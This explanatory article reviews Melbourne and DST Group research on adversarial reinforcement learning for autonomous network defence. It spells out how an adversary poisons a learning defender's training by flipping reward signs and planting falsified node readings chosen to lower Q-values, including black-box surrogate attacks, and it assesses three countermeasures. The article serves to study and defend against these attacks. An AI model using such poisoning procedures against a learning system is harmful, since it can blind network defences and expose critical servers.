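# Christopher Leckie and colleagues on adversarial reinforcement learning for autonomous network defence

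## The research project and the learning agent that defends a network

In autonomous network defence, software responds to computer intrusions without waiting for a human operator. It watches the network and decides which machines to cut off and which to keep running. In work published between 2018 and 2020, researchers at the University of Melbourne and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group (DST Group, part of the Department of Defence) studied a program that learns its responses by trial and error. They asked whether it could learn to protect a critical server, and whether an adversary could corrupt its training by falsifying what the program observed.

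Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, trained two agents to defend an emulated network of 32 nodes. The agents kept the server safe and preserved 21 and 20 nodes on average. When an adversary with full access to the learning model falsified two readings at a time during training, those averages fell to 3.3 and 4.9. The group then looked for countermeasures, with partial success.

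### Who did the work, and why

The earliest funding came in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds AI safety research and is concerned with large-scale risks from new technology. It awarded a grant to Benjamin Rubinstein, a machine learning researcher at Melbourne. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Benjamin Rubinstein*, lists the project under "AI Safety Research" and gives the sum as $98,532. According to the institute's *Security Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the plan was to write the adversary's task as an optimisation problem. Software would then search for the manipulation that best evades a trained model or corrupts its training data. Rubinstein wanted a tool that companies and agencies could use to attack their own systems. In the institute's *Cybersecurity and Machine Learning*, he compared this to walking around a castle looking for holes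 in the wall, and added that an attacker needs to succeed at only one point while the defender must protect them all.

The Australian Department of Defence funded the work on network agents through its Next Generation Technologies Fund, as part of the project "Adversarial Machine Learning for Cyber". The partners were DST Group, Data61 (the data research arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency), the University of Melbourne and Swinburne University. In January 2018 the project produced a scoping study, *Adversarial Machine Learning for Cyber-Security* (Abraham, de Vel and Montague, 2018), with three aims: build a platform that makes defensive decisions for a network under attack, find out how far manipulated data can mislead learning systems, and develop countermeasures.

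That study supports its concern mostly with incidents, two of which involve VirusTotal, an online service that runs files through several dozen commercial virus scanners. In 2014 the independent researcher Brandon Dixon found three hacking groups, two of them state-backed, using the service to refine malware. They added, deleted and changed lines of code until no scanner raised an alarm. Abraham and colleagues report the second incident as a belief, not an established fact. In that account, the Russian firm Kaspersky Lab submitted harmless system files labelled as malicious, and rival scanners trained on those samples began to flag legitimate files. The study also cites a 2010 paper by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, which counted vulnerability to adversaries among the main obstacles to using machine learning for intrusion detection, and the 2015 statement of AI research priorities by Stuart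 Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. That statement includes security in a short list of areas vital to enjoying the future benefits of machine learning. Abraham and colleagues take this to put adversarial machine learning in the same category as the safety of self-driving cars. The study has only a limited connection to the AI safety literature, and the adversaries it considers are economic competitors and hostile states.

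Two papers on network defence followed, the first at the GameSec conference in 2018. The second, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019), appeared at the IJCNN conference in 2020 and lists support from the Defence fund through Data61. The same nine people wrote both papers, five of them at Melbourne (Yi Han, Rubinstein, Tansu Alpcan, Sarah Erfani and Christopher Leckie) and four at DST Group (Tamas Abraham, Olivier de Vel, David Hubczenko and Paul Montague). In the 2018 paper, the names after the first two are in alphabetical order, so Leckie's place near the end doesn't indicate his share of the work.

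Leckie is a professor of computing whose research ranges from network management to detecting fraud and faults. ADM+S's *Christopher Leckie*, a biography from the research centre on automated decision-making where he is a chief investigator, mentions a focus on adversarial machine learning. He has spoken in public about cyber security; Utility Magazine's *Defending against denial of service attacks* announced his talk on attacks that flood a service with traffic. He appears to have made no public statement about AI risk, so his position has to be inferred from the papers he co-wrote. The nearest thing to a group position is an unsigned web page from the University of Melbourne's AI Assurance Lab, which warns that adversaries who know a learning system is monitoring them can change their behaviour to "poison" its training. The university names Leckie as its theme leader for AI assurance. His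 interest in the subject has continued beyond the Defence project. His staff profile, the University of Melbourne's *Prof Christopher Leckie*, lists a 2025 research contract titled "Adversarial Reinforcement Learning: Attacks and Defences", though the title doesn't show whether the contract continues the network work.

### How the agent learns

In a conventional network, each switch has its own control unit, and reconfiguring the whole network takes time. A software-defined network puts all the switches under one programmable controller. Applications send their requirements to the controller, which translates them into low-level rules that the switches use to forward traffic. This suits an automated defender because a single program can read the state of the entire network from the controller and isolate or reconnect a machine by sending the controller a command. The group used OpenDaylight,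 an open-source controller, and built its networks in Mininet, a program that emulates switches and links on ordinary computers.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each time step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$ of its environment and chooses an action $a_t$. It then receives a numerical reward $r_t$ and observes the next state. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, written $\pi$. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. It has to work that out from the rewards, and since an action may pay off only much later, what it tries to maximise is the discounted sum of all rewards to come:

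$$R_t = \sum_{\tau=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\tau-t} r_\tau$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 (it may equal 1) and sets how much weight future rewards receive. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now.

A Q-value is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. If the agent knew the best achievable Q-value of every action, it could pick the action with the highest. Q-learning estimates these values step by step. The value of an action should equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next, so the algorithm moves each estimate towards that sum.

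For small problems, a table can hold all the Q-values. For larger ones, a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$ has to approximate them, which makes learning unstable. The Deep Q-Network, the standard remedy, stores past experiences in a buffer and trains on samples drawn from it, which breaks up the correlation between consecutive experiences. It also computes its learning targets with a second copy of the network, whose parameters $\theta^-$ are updated only periodically, and clips rewards to the range from −1 to 1. Abraham and colleagues point out that in a hostile setting, one corrupted experience in the buffer can affect many later rounds of training.

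One flaw remains in the Deep Q-Network. If the same noisy estimates serve both to pick the best next action and to say how good it is, the agent will tend to pick actions whose values it has overestimated. Double Deep Q-Network, or DDQN, splits the two jobs. The current network picks the action and the frozen copy evaluates it. Take an experience $(s, a, s', r)$, where $s'$ is the next state. In training round $i$ the action picked for $s'$, here called $b$, is

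$$b = \arg\max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta_i)$$

and the learning target $y$ is the reward plus the frozen copy's discounted value for $b$:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', b; \theta_i^-)$$

The algorithm adjusts $\theta_i$ to reduce the loss, which is the squared gap between estimate and target, averaged over experiences:

$$L_i(\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s, a; \theta_i) - y\big)^2\Big]$$

Suppose, for example, that an action earned a reward of 0.8 and the current network assigns its highest value for the next move to isolating a certain node. The frozen copy assigns that move a value of 3.0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is 0.8 + 2.7 = 3.5. If the current network had valued the original action at 3.1, the error is 0.4 and the loss for this experience is 0.16. The group's agent also used prioritised experience replay, which draws experiences with large errors more often. The target depends on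 both $r$ and $s'$, so an adversary who can falsify either one can change what the agent learns.

The other method, Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic (A3C), learns the policy directly. One part of the model, the actor, gives the probability of choosing each action in a given state. A second part, the critic, estimates the total reward to expect from that state. Training raises the probability of actions that turn out better than the critic's estimate and lowers that of actions that turn out worse. The difference between the result and the estimate is the "advantage" in the name. Several copies of the agent explore different parts of the problem at once, and each updates a shared model whenever it has an update ready.

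### Kinds of attack on a learning system

The group took its vocabulary from a taxonomy by Marco Barreno and colleagues of attacks on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. The taxonomy divides attacks mainly by when they occur. A poisoning attack, "causative" in the papers, tampers with the data an agent learns from so that it learns bad behaviour. An evasion attack, "exploratory" in the papers, manipulates the inputs to a model that has already been trained. The hackers who reworked their malware on VirusTotal were using evasion, and the mislabelled system files would count as poisoning.

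Han and colleagues concentrated on poisoning because they assumed a defender that keeps updating its model while in service, which gives an adversary continuing opportunities to feed it false data. This assumption limits where the results apply. An agent trained once in a sealed laboratory and then frozen would not give an adversary those opportunities, though evasion would still be possible.

Attacks also differ in what the adversary knows. In a white-box attack, the adversary has access to the model being trained and can compute which false information would do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the adversary lacks this access, so it trains a surrogate model and plans the attack on that, hoping it will also work on the original.

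Attacks also differ in aim. In Barreno's scheme, an indiscriminate attack degrades overall performance, while a targeted attack is directed at a particular input or kind of input. The terms have narrower meanings in the 2018 paper, where they apply to an agent that takes a sequence of actions. An indiscriminate attack is meant to stop the agent from taking the action it currently rates as best, which may be a poor action early in training. A targeted attack is meant to stop it from taking the action a fully trained agent would take at that point, which the adversary must know beforehand.

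### From eight switches to 32 nodes

The scoping study contains the first version of the defender. Abraham and colleagues set up eight switches and three hosts in Mininet. Two hosts belonged to the attacker, who already controlled Switches 1 and 2, and the third was the critical server. At every step, the attacker could take all the nodes adjacent to those already compromised. The defender saw the state of the whole network and could turn off one link per step, but it could not protect the server by disconnecting it.

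A basic Q-learning agent cut the link between Switches 4 and 7, then the link between Switches 3 and 5. Both cuts were necessary to save the server, and cutting any other link was redundant. A person might instead have begun with the links next to the infected switches. The network is small enough to check the answer by hand, so the trial is a useful but modest test of whether the method works.

The same study already outlines the larger network that the 2018 paper uses. It has 32 nodes in four subnets, joined by a central backbone, with 48 links in all. The critical server starts at node 3.8 (subnet 3, node 8) and can move to 3.9 or 4.5. The intruder starts with footholds at nodes 1.5, 2.7 and 3.6, the last of which is in the server's subnet.

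At each step the defender receives one bit for every node (1 if compromised, 0 if clean) and one for every link (1 if up, 0 if down), 80 bits altogether. That allows about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ combinations, too many for a table of Q-values, so a neural network is needed instead. The agent then picks one of 68 actions. It can isolate and patch any of the 32 nodes, reconnect any of them, migrate the server to one of three locations, or do nothing. It can handle only one node per step.

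The agent's view of the network is nearly accurate, because Han and colleagues assume a detection system that catches 90% of compromised nodes and raises no false alarms, at least until an adversary interferes with it. They do not model how detection works. In the second paper, they report that the exact detection rate had no obvious effect on the final results in their experiments as long as it was reasonable (for example, 75% or above).

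The intruder does not learn. It knows the full layout of the network and follows a fixed rule, infecting a node only if the node is closer to the backbone, on the backbone, or in the server's subnet. It cannot skip nodes along its path, which helps the defender a good deal because isolating a single node can close a whole route. The 2018 paper describes the contest as a two-player zero-sum game, in which the intruder's payoff is the negative of the defender's. But because the intruder's strategy is fixed in advance, the agent learns an approximate best response to that one strategy.

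### The reward

How the agent behaves depends on what earns it reward. The 2018 paper lists the ingredients in words, and the second paper gives a formula built from nearly the same ones. If the intruder has taken a critical server, or if the agent has tried something invalid such as isolating a node that is already isolated, the reward for that step is −1. Otherwise, with the terms regrouped, it is

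$$r_t = 1 - \beta^t \Big(\frac{\alpha\, U_t}{|N|} + r_c\, C_t\Big) - r_m\, M_t$$

Here $|N|$ is the number of nodes in the network, $U_t$ the number that cannot reach the critical server after step $t$, and $C_t$ the number newly compromised in that step. The constant $r_c$ is the penalty for each newly compromised node, and $r_m$ is the penalty for migrating the server. $M_t$ equals 1 when the action is a migration and 0 otherwise. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are at least 1. When $\beta$ exceeds 1, the penalties grow at every step, which pushes the agent to finish quickly. The term with $U_t$ addresses a danger that Abraham and colleagues had foreseen, that an agent that was not penalized for lost services would shut down everything non-critical at the first sign of trouble.

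For a worked example, take 32 nodes and the invented values $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 1.1$, $r_c = 0.05$ and $r_m = 0.2$. Suppose that at step 2 four nodes cannot reach the server, the intruder has just taken one more, and the agent has not migrated anything. Since $1.1^2 = 1.21$, the reward is

$$1 - \frac{4}{32} \times 1.21 - 1 \times 0.05 \times 1.21 \approx 0.79$$

If the agent had migrated the server in that step, it would have earned 0.59. The same situation at step 6 would bring only 0.69, because $\beta^t$ has risen to 1.77.

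Suppose the agent could have isolated a more central node at step 2, stopping the intruder at once but leaving eleven nodes cut off. That earns 0.58, less than the 0.79 for the less drastic move. But if the less drastic move lets the intruder reach the server one step later, it totals 0.79 − 0.9, or about −0.11, over the two steps with $\gamma = 0.9$. The drastic move, followed by a quiet step with the same eleven nodes cut off, totals about 1.07. A well-trained agent's Q-values reflect this difference, so it will give up the extra nodes.

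### What the agents learned without interference

Han and colleagues trained both agents until the reward per episode had been stable for some time. The DDQN agent learned to isolate node 3.6 first, then 1.3, 2.2 and 2.1. It preserved 21 of the 32 nodes, meaning that they stayed uncompromised and could still reach the server. The A3C agent isolated nodes 1.5, 3.3, 2.2 and 2.1 and preserved 20.

Each agent directly isolated only one of the three footholds, and each chose a different one. Neither isolated node 2.7, the foothold in the second subnet. Both isolated nodes 2.2 and 2.1 in that subnet instead, likely because an agent can act on only one node per step. While it deals with one foothold, the intruder can advance from the other two, and by then a node further along the route is a better place to stop it. Neither sequence includes migrating the server.

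The 2018 paper labels both outcomes optimal, which is better read as the best policy each agent settled on, since the A3C agent preserved one node fewer than the DDQN agent. Han and colleagues also do not report how a simple hand-written rule would have done on the same network, so the results show that learning can find a workable defence here, but not that it beats a simpler one. This matters less for the question of tampering, where they compare the same agent trained on clean and on falsified data.

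## How false rewards and false readings corrupt the agent's training

An adversary can falsify two parts of an experience $(s, a, s', r)$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. Han and colleagues tried both on the 32-node network. Falsified rewards slowed the agent's training but did not change what it finally learned. When they falsified states instead, two wrong readings per step were enough to ruin what the agent learned.

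### Flipping the sign of rewards

The first attack reverses the sign of selected rewards, so that a good outcome counts as a bad one or the other way round. The adversary may alter up to 5% of all the experiences the agent collects, and between one and five in each training round. It picks them by their effect on the loss. With $Q$ for the agent's estimate and $y$ for its learning target, the derivative for a single experience is

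$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r} = 2\,(y - Q)$$

The adversary considers only experiences where $r$ and this derivative have opposite signs, and flips the sign of $r$ in the one whose derivative has the largest absolute value.

If an experience has a reward of 0.8 and a discounted future value of 2.7, its target is 3.5. When the agent's current estimate is 3.9, the derivative is −0.8 and the experience qualifies for a flip. Flipping the reward's sign lowers the target to 1.9 and raises the loss from 0.16 to 4. When the estimate is 3.1, the derivative is +0.8 and the adversary skips the experience. The reason given in the 2018 paper is that a flip would then decrease the loss. That holds for a small change in the reward, but a flip is a large change and would raise the loss here from 0.16 to 1.44. For a positive reward, a flip lowers the loss only if the target exceeds the estimate by more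 than the reward itself. The rule therefore excludes some damaging flips, and a stronger attack may well be possible within the same 5% budget.

The attack increased the DDQN agent's loss, but the agent still learned the optimal actions, sometimes after a significant delay. This is probably because a large loss doesn't necessarily lead to a bad policy. If the adversary flipped the sign of 5% of rewards at random, the average reward for every action would shrink by a tenth ($0.95r - 0.05r = 0.9r$), and the ranking of the actions would not change. Chosen flips do more harm than random ones, but this rule selects flips that cause a large error anywhere, whether or not the error makes a bad action look best.

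Han and colleagues call the attack an extreme case of the corrupted reward channel problem. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, define that problem as learning to optimise the true reward when the observed reward may be wrong because of a faulty sensor, a software bug or a hijacked channel. In one of their examples, a household robot gets the maximum reward reading whenever it stands in the shower, because the water shorts out the sensor. They also prove that if there are no limits on how the reward can be corrupted, every agent's worst-case shortfall in true reward is at least half that of the worst agent.

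The comparison slightly overstates the attack. The shower misleads the robot every time, so further experience only confirms the mistake. With a 5% budget, true rewards outnumber false ones by nineteen to one, and the agent can usually recover. The outcome may also depend on the task. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly when an adversary with a limited budget can force a chosen policy on a learner in linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features. Some of these problems resist such attacks unless the adversary has a large budget, even if the learner uses a standard algorithm with no protection. The 2018 results could mean that the network task is one of the resistant kind or that the flipping rule was too weak.

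### Falsifying two readings per step

The second attack changes what the agent observes, without tampering with the reward channel. After each step, the adversary adds one false positive reading (a clean node reported as compromised) and one false negative (a compromised node reported as clean). If $\delta$ stands for the two changes, the agent learns from $(s, a, s' + \delta, r')$ instead of $(s, a, s', r)$. The reward becomes $r'$ because it depends partly on which nodes appear compromised.

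Vahid Behzadan and Arslan Munir had already shown in 2017 that an adversary can poison a Deep Q-Network by perturbing the states it observes. They used methods designed to find the smallest change that misleads an image classifier. A node's status is a single bit, which leaves no room for a slight change, so Han and colleagues simply try the nodes one by one. Against the DDQN agent, the procedure runs as follows:

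1. Find the action $a'$ with the highest Q-value in the true next state $s'$.
2. Mark each compromised node as clean in turn, compute the new Q-value of $a'$, and restore the node. The node that gives the lowest value becomes the false negative.
3. Do the same with each clean node marked as compromised. The node that gives the lowest value becomes the false positive.
4. Apply both changes together and pass the result to the agent.

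Against A3C, which has no Q-values, the adversary minimises the probability of choosing $a'$ instead.

A network of three nodes is enough to follow the steps. Suppose the intruder holds node A, nodes B and C are clean, and C is next to the critical server. The agent can isolate any one of them, and its Q-values (invented here) are these:

| Reported as compromised | Isolate A | Isolate B | Isolate C |
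|---|---|---|---|
| A (the truth) | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| None | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| A and B | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| A and C | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| C only | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The best action is to isolate A. A is the only compromised node, so it is the only possible false negative. For the false positive, marking B lowers the value of isolating A to 2.1, while marking C lowers it to 1.6, so the adversary picks C. After both changes, the agent sees C as the only compromised node. It isolates C, which is clean, and leaves the intruder in A free to move.

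Besides causing that wrong move, the false state enters the learning target for the action the agent took before. If that action earned 0.8 and $\gamma = 0.9$, its true target is 0.8 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.5. With the false readings, the best next action appears to be worth only 2.3, and the target falls to 2.87 even if the reward stays the same. (For simplicity, both copies of the network hold the same values here.) Another action worth 3.1 in the earlier state now looks better than the one the agent should have learned. Over many episodes, such errors spread back from the later decisions to the first.

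The search needs few evaluations because it tests each change separately. At the start of an episode on the 32-node network, with three compromised nodes and 29 clean ones, it needs 32, whereas testing every pair of one compromised and one clean node would take 87. But it can miss two changes that have little effect separately and a large effect together. The attack that Han and colleagues measured is therefore not the worst that two false readings per step could do.

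### Results on the 32-node network

DDQN preserved an average of 3.3 nodes and A3C an average of 4.9 against an adversary with full access to the model and a free choice of nodes. Han and colleagues repeated each set of experiments 15 to 25 times and sorted the runs by whether the attack had no effect, reduced the number of preserved nodes, or caused the loss of the critical server. With so few runs, a single run shifts a percentage by four to seven points. The drop from 21 preserved nodes to 3.3 is far too large to be due to chance, but small differences between versions of the attack are less reliable.

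This adversary is unrealistically strong because, although it changes only two readings at a time, over a whole training run it must be able to falsify the reading from almost any node. A machine under the intruder's control might plausibly report itself as clean. Making a clean machine look compromised is harder, since the adversary would have to tamper with the detection system or the messages it sends. Han and colleagues therefore counted which nodes the unrestricted attack had picked most often, and allowed the adversary only two nodes for false positives and two for false negatives. For false positives against DDQN, they replaced node 3.4 with 4.1 because both permitted nodes would otherwise have been directly connected to the server, which they considered unlikely in practice.

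| Attack | Defender | Permitted false positives | Permitted false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | DDQN | 3.5, 4.1 | 2.7, 3.6 |
| Indiscriminate | A3C | 1.3, 3.5 | 1.5, 2.7 |
| Targeted | DDQN | 3.5, 4.1 | 1.5, 2.1 |
| Targeted | A3C | 1.4, 2.6 | 2.4, 4.1 |

In the indiscriminate attacks, the adversary could create false negatives only at the intruder's three footholds. The restriction weakened the attack, and the limit on false negatives weakened it more than the limit on false positives. That makes sense because, as the intruder spreads, more compromised nodes fall outside the list and the adversary cannot hide them. Even so, the agents preserved on average less than half as many nodes as without tampering.

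The attack was only slightly less effective when the adversary had no access to the defender's model. Han and colleagues trained several surrogate models, both DDQN and A3C, with a different number of hidden layers from the defender's network. Each could keep the server safe on its own. The adversary used a surrogate to choose the false readings, then fed them to the real defender. This worked even when the surrogate and defender used different algorithms, whether a DDQN surrogate was used against an A3C defender or the reverse. DDQN and A3C learn in different ways, but on this network they apparently come to depend on similar information.

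Targeted attacks, which aim at the actions of a fully trained agent, did more damage than indiscriminate ones, especially against DDQN. They avoid steering the agent away from poor actions early in training, which would be wasted effort. Han and colleagues found it less effective to push the agent towards one particular bad action at each step. They describe the adversary's knowledge of the fully trained agent's sequence of actions as an extreme case. This assumption fits poorly with the black-box runs of the targeted attack, in which the adversary cannot see the model but still knows what it will eventually do.

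Finally, they let the adversary poison only the first three steps of each training episode. They tested this on DDQN with an A3C surrogate and on A3C with full access. The attacks were weaker in every case but still effective. The restriction is milder than it sounds, because each agent's untampered defence consists of four isolations, and the agent chooses the last three from the states after steps one, two and three.

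### Random errors compared with chosen ones

Two wrong readings out of 80 bits might do harm simply because they are wrong, in which case any unreliable sensor would be as dangerous as an adversary. Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Software-Defined Networking*, a June 2019 preprint of the group's second paper, tested this in an appendix. They returned to the 32-node network, gave the adversary full access and compared four attacks:

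- flipping the sign of rewards, as before;
- choosing the false positive and the false negative at random;
- choosing them to minimise the reward whenever the agent takes the optimal action, and to maximise it whenever the agent takes any other;
- choosing them to make the agent's best next action look bad, as in the main attack.

The first two had little effect on the actions the agent finally learned. The third did have an effect, but a smaller one than the fourth, even though the third requires an adversary who knows the optimal action in each state. This may be because one false reading can change the immediate reward only by a limited amount, while a Q-value also includes all the later consequences the agent expects. The more important result is that the same number and kind of errors, placed at random, barely affected the agent's training, so the damage in the main attack comes from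 the choice of nodes.

In the preprint, Leckie and colleagues note that this contradicts earlier work. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues found in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that even a "naive" attack, which adds random noise to the state, degrades the performance of deep reinforcement learning agents. Leckie and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences between the scenarios: the size of the state, the available actions, and the use of a gradient-based attack that steers the agent towards the worst possible action. The first two may matter, but the gradient-based attack is separate from the naive one in the 2017 paper, so it can't explain why the naive one worked.

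A better explanation is how the naive attack works. At each step, Pattanaik and colleagues draw random noise several times, use the agent's own value estimates to see which draw leads to the worst action, and keep that one. This crude search is closer to the Australian group's main attack than to its random version. Pattanaik and colleagues also applied it to agents that had finished training, which makes it an evasion attack, whereas the Australian experiment tested whether noise spoils learning, so the two findings are compatible. Random errors can still harm a defender after training. In *The MAL Simulator* (2026), a 1% rate of false alerts at test time cut a learned defender's mean return from −6,501 to −62,453.

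### A larger network that the attacker sees only in part

In the 2018 experiments, the attacker knew the whole layout of the network. The second paper drops that assumption and moves to a network of 100 nodes and 172 links. The defender still sees the whole network, but the attacker knows only 34 nodes in one setup and 51 in the other. The attacker trains a DDQN surrogate on the part it can see and uses the same surrogate against both the DDQN and the A3C defender.

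Partial knowledge limits the intrusion as well as the poisoning, because the intruder can move to a neighbouring node only over a link it knows. Without any tampering, the defender preserves 92 nodes against an intruder who knows 34, and 82 against one who knows 51. In the second case, it isolates nodes 90, 53, 62, 22 and 31, in that order. Anyone who directly compared the number of nodes preserved under attack in the two cases would therefore attribute to the poisoning a ten-node difference that the intrusion alone had caused.

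An adversary that sees more of the network also has more nodes to choose from when it plants false readings. In the preprint, Han and colleagues suggest that which nodes are visible matters more than how many. The attack repeatedly targets a small set of nodes where false readings do the most damage, and the researchers expect it to grow stronger as the adversary controls more of that set. They left open how few nodes would be enough, as a question for later work.

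Leckie and colleagues allowed the adversary four, six or eight possible false positives and two possible false negatives, and let it plant one or two pairs of false readings per step. Allowing more than two false negatives made no obvious difference. For a given number of false readings per step, a shorter list of permitted nodes weakened the attack, partly because the adversary more often ran out of nodes and had to leave a step unpoisoned. In the strongest version, with eight possible false positives and two pairs per step, the intruder took the critical server in almost 100% of the runs, even though the adversary saw only part of the network and had no access to the defender's model.

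Surprisingly, with six possible false positives, one pair per step did more harm than two. According to the preprint, this is probably because the single pair poisons more steps. If the adversary can use each node only once in an episode, six nodes last for six steps when it uses one at a time and for three when it uses two. The defence on this network takes five isolations, so the faster adversary would run out of false positives before the agent had made all its decisions. The preprint does not give the number of steps poisoned in each case, which would confirm or refute this explanation. If the explanation is right, it helps the attacker in practice, since one false alarm per step should also be harder to notice than two.

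### How much the black-box attacker has to know

The preprint concludes that keeping the model secret is not effective protection, because an attack planned on a surrogate works nearly as well. The lists of permitted nodes complicate this conclusion, because in 2018 they came from unrestricted attacks with full access to the model, and the black-box runs reused them. The surrogate determined which node to falsify at each step, but only from a list built with information from inside the defender's model.

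The 2019 procedure is closer to a real black-box attack. The adversary first runs its attack with one pair of false readings per step and no restriction on the nodes, then keeps the nodes it picked most often. The lists still differ between the DDQN and A3C defenders, although the adversary uses the same surrogate to plan both attacks. This is presumably because the defenders' choices during training lead the network into different states. The 2018 lists fit this explanation. Each agent's list of false negatives includes the node that the agent isolates first when untampered (3.6 for DDQN, 1.5 for A3C), and the other agent's list omits it.

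An adversary outside the laboratory would need a way to get such a list. It could first run the unrestricted attack on the real defender, but that requires the power to falsify any node it can see, which the restriction is meant to rule out. Or it could rehearse on its own copy of the defender, but to build one it would have to know or guess which learning algorithm the defender uses. The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the preprint makes, namely that hiding the model's parameters offers little protection. They don't settle whether hiding the algorithm would help.

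A direct test would be to attack an A3C defender with the list made for DDQN, and a DDQN defender with the list made for A3C. The 2018 lists suggest that an indiscriminate attack would keep some of its effect, since node 3.5 is a permitted false positive and node 2.7 a permitted false negative against both defenders. The two lists for targeted attacks have no node in common in either role, so those attacks could lose much more of their effect if the adversary guessed the algorithm wrong.

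## Countermeasures and where they fail

Since hiding the model's parameters offers little protection, a defender that keeps learning after deployment needs a way to learn from readings that may be false. Leckie and his colleagues tried three methods. The first raises certain rewards, the second compresses the state before the agent learns from it, and the third tries to find the false readings and reverse them. Each helped in at least one experiment, but the group didn't test any of them against an adversary who knew about the defence.

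### Raising the reward for chosen actions

In 2018, Han and colleagues presented their first defence as a form of adversarial training. In the usual version, the developer of a classifier alters a training example slightly, keeps its correct label and adds it back to the training data, so that the classifier learns to give the same answer for both. The network agent has no correct labels to learn from, so the group altered the reward instead. If the reward $r$ is positive and the agent did not pick the action at random, the defender replaces $r$ with

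$$\min(1,\ 1.05\,r)$$

The reasoning is that when the poisoning begins, the agent is probably still choosing the best action it knows. A positive reward suggests that the action was fairly good, and the adversary is trying to discourage the agent from choosing it, so a small bonus helps counter the poisoning.

The group tested this on the DDQN agent against the indiscriminate white-box attack, which was allowed two nodes for each kind of false reading. Training became much less vulnerable to the attack. Without an attack, the agent still learned the optimal actions, although the bonus could delay that learning.

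The bonus is small compared with the harm a false reading can do. In the three-node example, false readings lowered a learning target from 3.5 to 2.87, a loss of 18%. The action had earned 0.8, so its bonus adds only 0.04 to the target. Later steps also earn bonuses, but if all the rewards are positive, the bonuses together cannot raise the total by more than 5%. The bonus also goes to whichever action the agent currently prefers. Once the adversary makes a wrong action look best, the defence will encourage that action as long as it earns a positive reward, which many mediocre actions do.

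In the 2019 preprint, Han and colleagues report that the method did not work well on the 100-node network. One possible reason is that the attacks there can plant twice as many false readings per step, while the bonus stays the same size.

### Compressing the state

The preprint describes a second defence in an appendix. During a pre-training stage, the DDQN agent acts at random and its neural network does not change. The defender uses the resulting data to build a mapping that turns the many bits of a state into fewer numbers, and the agent then learns only from mapped states. Han and colleagues compared two standard methods, principal component analysis and factor analysis, both of which describe many correlated readings by a few underlying quantities. Factor analysis gave the best results. They also tried three loss functions and saw no obvious difference.

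The defence usually defeated the calculated attack if the adversary had planted only random false readings during pre-training. It did not work if the adversary used the calculated attack from the start, because the attack then poisoned the mapping itself.

The group reasoned that the mapping adds some randomness. The adversary does not know the mapping, so false readings chosen in the original space may have no effect in the new one. That may be right, but it fits poorly with the success of the group's own black-box attacks. Another possible explanation is that genuine readings are correlated, because an intrusion spreads along links, and the mapping smooths away false readings that do not fit the pattern.

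*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a more recent defence, relies on this second idea. It protects learned control programs in mobile networks against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular change in the input. It projects each state onto a subspace learned from clean states. Recovery stayed at 100% even with 8 clean states instead of the default 2,048. If so few were enough for the Australian defender, it would need only a very short trusted period before the attack. But the method assumes that the trigger lies entirely outside the clean subspace, and an adversary whose false readings look like an ordinary intrusion would break that assumption.

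### Reversing the false readings

The inversion defence, the main countermeasure in the second paper, runs the attack backwards. The adversary looks for the changes $\delta$ that most lower the value of the agent's best action, so the defender looks for the changes $\delta'$ that most raise it. Ideally, $\delta' = -\delta$ and the false readings cancel out. For DDQN, the procedure is as follows:

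1. Find the action with the highest Q-value in the state as received.
2. Mark each node reported as compromised as clean in turn, compute the new Q-value of that action, and restore the node. The nodes that give the highest values are the suspected false positives.
3. Do the same with each node reported as clean, marking it as compromised. The nodes that give the highest values are the suspected false negatives.
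4. Reverse as many suspected readings of each kind as the defender assumes the adversary plants per step. Train on the corrected experience, either alone or together with the one received.

For A3C, the defender maximises the probability of the action instead. The defender does not need to know which nodes the adversary can see or falsify. However, the procedure repairs only the state and leaves the reward as it was when the false readings arrived.

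In the three-node example, the intruder holds node A, but the agent receives a state in which only C is compromised. The Q-values below are the earlier ones, with one more invented row for B and C:

| Reported as compromised | Isolate A | Isolate C |
|---|---|---|
| C only (as received) | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| None | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| A and C | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| B and C | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| A (the truth) | 3.0 | 1.5 |

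The best action in the received state is to isolate C, the only node reported as compromised and so the only possible false positive. To correct the false negative, the defender marks A as compromised rather than B, because isolating C then has a value of 2.0 instead of 1.8. With C unmarked and A marked, the state correctly shows A as the only compromised node. If the reward has not changed, the learning target for the previous action rises from 2.87 back to 3.5.

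### When the search starts from the wrong action

The defender was partly lucky here, because the argument that $\delta'$ cancels $\delta$ requires both to act on the same action. The adversary had lowered the value of isolating A, while the defender raised the value of isolating C. If isolating C were worth 2.2 instead of 1.8 when B and C are reported, the defender would mark B, and the "corrected" state would show B as the only compromised node, with the intruder still hidden in A. Had the defender started from isolating A, it would have picked the right node in either case, because marking A gives 1.6 and marking B only 0.9.

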